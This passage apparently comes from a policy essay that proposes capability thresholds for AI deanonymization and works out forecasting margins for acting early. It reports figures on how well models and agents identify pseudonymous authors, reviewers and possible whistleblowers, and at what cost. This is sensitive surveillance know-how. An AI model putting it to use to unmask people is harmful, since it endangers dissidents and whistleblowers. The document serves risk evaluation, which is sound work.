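**Recall at fixed precision and pool size** would detect the ability to match a whole platform against a large database. Fixing both numbers prevents a developer from raising the score by accepting more wrong answers or searching a smaller pool. But the choice of targets can still change the score. A test on people who hide their jobs would give a much lower figure than the one on Hacker News users, so the threshold must also specify the targets and the match prior.

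The result also depends on the whole system, including its database, search method and prompts. A model could stay under the limit in the developer's test and still exceed it in a better system built by someone else. The evidence for a million candidates is still extrapolated.

**Gain over a skilled investigator** is the trigger closest to how companies judge other dangers. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons, for example, considers how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. This kind of trigger excludes abilities that add nothing to what people can already do. It is a weaker fit for deanonymization, where the danger may come from doing ordinary detective work cheaply. Lermen and colleagues say that their models use the same clues a skilled investigator would recognise, and that the main change is the lower cost. Someone could therefore use a model to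 search an entire forum without setting off a trigger that required better-than-human accuracy.

That is why the illustrative level includes cost. The agent that Paleka and colleagues tested passed that level for profiling, but the comparison covered only seven people, all already known by name. The investigators could also use AI services, so the agent's lead over people with 2021 tools might have been larger. Gloire and Mitra compared people and models at identifying authors, but they used graduate researchers and lists of five names. A direct test would give investigators and an agent the same pseudonymous accounts to identify and the same budget.

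**Cost per correct identification** shows when a search becomes cheap enough to run on everyone. Lermen and colleagues' agent is already below $10 for Hacker News users, but its cost range for the career forum extends above that. The average can mislead because it mostly reflects the people who are easiest to find. A searcher who identifies 1,000 careless users at $2 each and one dissident at $2,000 pays an average of about $4. A government searching for a particular critic may be willing to pay thousands of dollars. The figure also falls whenever computing gets cheaper, even if models don't improve, and it leaves out the harm to people whom the system wrongly names.

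**Success against exposed groups** focuses on the people with the most to lose, such as whistleblowers, whose situation differs greatly from the large-scale tests. An employer investigating a leak may have only 200 suspects, with years of emails and reports from each. Extending the Hacker News trend to 200 candidates gives a recall of about 78% at 90% precision. That figure doesn't apply directly to a whistleblower, because a single careful complaint contains far less information than an account's history. But it does show that a threshold set for a million candidates could miss a serious danger in a small workplace.

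Researchers have good reasons not to test their methods on real whistleblowers. Lermen and colleagues, for example, avoided truly pseudonymous Hacker News and Reddit accounts for ethical reasons. It would be safer to have volunteers write realistic complaints about their own workplaces, then give the system a staff list and samples of everyone's writing. Even if the system identified no one correctly, a developer would need at least 59 independent volunteers to show with 95% confidence that the success rate was below 5%. Volunteers may be less careful than people who fear losing their jobs, so the test might overstate the risk. Until someone runs it, any estimate for whistleblowers is a guess based on results for other people.

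**Naming from a single text** is the easiest of the five to test before release, and anyone with access to the model could do it. Fable 5.2 is far above the illustrative 25% threshold for conference reviews. It also named the reviewer for 78% of reviews in *Nature* journals, excluding those that a detector classed as AI-written. These measurements apply mainly to people who have published under their own names.

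The mix of people in the test can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. On the conference reviews, Fable 5.2 named none of the reviewers it rated 0 for familiarity and was right about 76% of reviews by those it rated 3. If each group supplied half of the reviews, the model would score 38% and cross the threshold. If three quarters came from the people it rated 0, it would score 19% and stay below it. Developers should use the same private texts for every model and report each group separately. They should define the groups by facts about the writers, such as how much they have published, because familiarity ratings change from one model to the next.

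The developer should also try hard to make the model succeed. Companies that sign the EU code have to test a model at least as thoroughly as the people who might misuse it would. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a minimum estimate of what a model can do. For author identification, trying hard would mean using the highest reasoning effort and testing several prompts. Desai and colleagues did neither in their main tests.

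No single trigger covers every danger. A test on single texts misses agents that search the web, and a test with a large pool of candidates misses an employer who has only 200 suspects. If a developer could run only two tests, the best pair would be the single-text test and the whistleblower test. The first takes few enough resources to run on every model, and the second covers the people whom a correct identification would harm most.

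### How early to act

Companies already accept that they should act before a model reaches a dangerous level. Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn it if a model could reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Anthropic once required a safety buffer based on a sixfold increase in scale. In its account of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admits that the tests in one area weren't designed to establish this buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict one with its methods. A buffer is useful only if the company knows how large its forecasting errors are.

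For pool matching, those errors can be roughly estimated. Suppose a developer must act when recall at 90% precision reaches 50% among 1 million candidates. It has measured recall in pools of up to 89,000 and extrapolates to a pool about 11 times larger. When Rocher and colleagues forecast the accuracy of machine-learning methods in pools ten times larger, they were typically off by 10.2 percentage points.

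If errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the true value will be more than 17 points above the forecast only 5% of the time (1.645 × 10.2 = 16.8). The developer should then act when the forecast reaches

50 − 17 = 33%

The published forecast for the Hacker News system is 45% recall, so the developer should already have acted. At that forecast, there is about a three in ten chance that the true recall is above 50%.

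The developer may also need time to build safeguards. If that takes one model generation, the alert level has to be low enough to allow for the next model's improvement. Between recent models, the median gain was 0.26 in log-odds and the largest was 0.80. Subtracting these from the log-odds of 33% gives the lower alert levels in the table.

| What the developer allows for | Forecast at which it should act |
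|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Forecasting error | 33% |
| Forecasting error and a median gain from the next model | 28% |
| Forecasting error and the largest recent gain | 18% |

These levels are approximate. The 10.2-point error is for forecasts of correctness, and recall at fixed precision may be harder to forecast. The gains are for naming authors from memory, and pool matching could improve faster or slower. A developer without better figures should treat the margins as minimums.

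A large margin also causes false alarms. If a system's true recall among a million people were 25%, random forecasting error would push the estimate above 33% about one time in five. That might be acceptable if the alert only required more tests, but it would be disruptive if the alert stopped a release. A sensible policy would require further testing when the estimate passed 33%, and restrictions only when the developer could no longer rule out a true recall of 50%.

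Testing directly on a million candidates would reduce the margin much more than improving the forecast would. With 987 targets, as in the Hacker News experiment, sampling error would require a margin of only about three points, so the developer could wait until measured recall reached 47%. But assembling a million people's profiles would create a database that others could steal or misuse. A large platform that already holds the profiles could run the test on its own servers and give the developer only the success rate.
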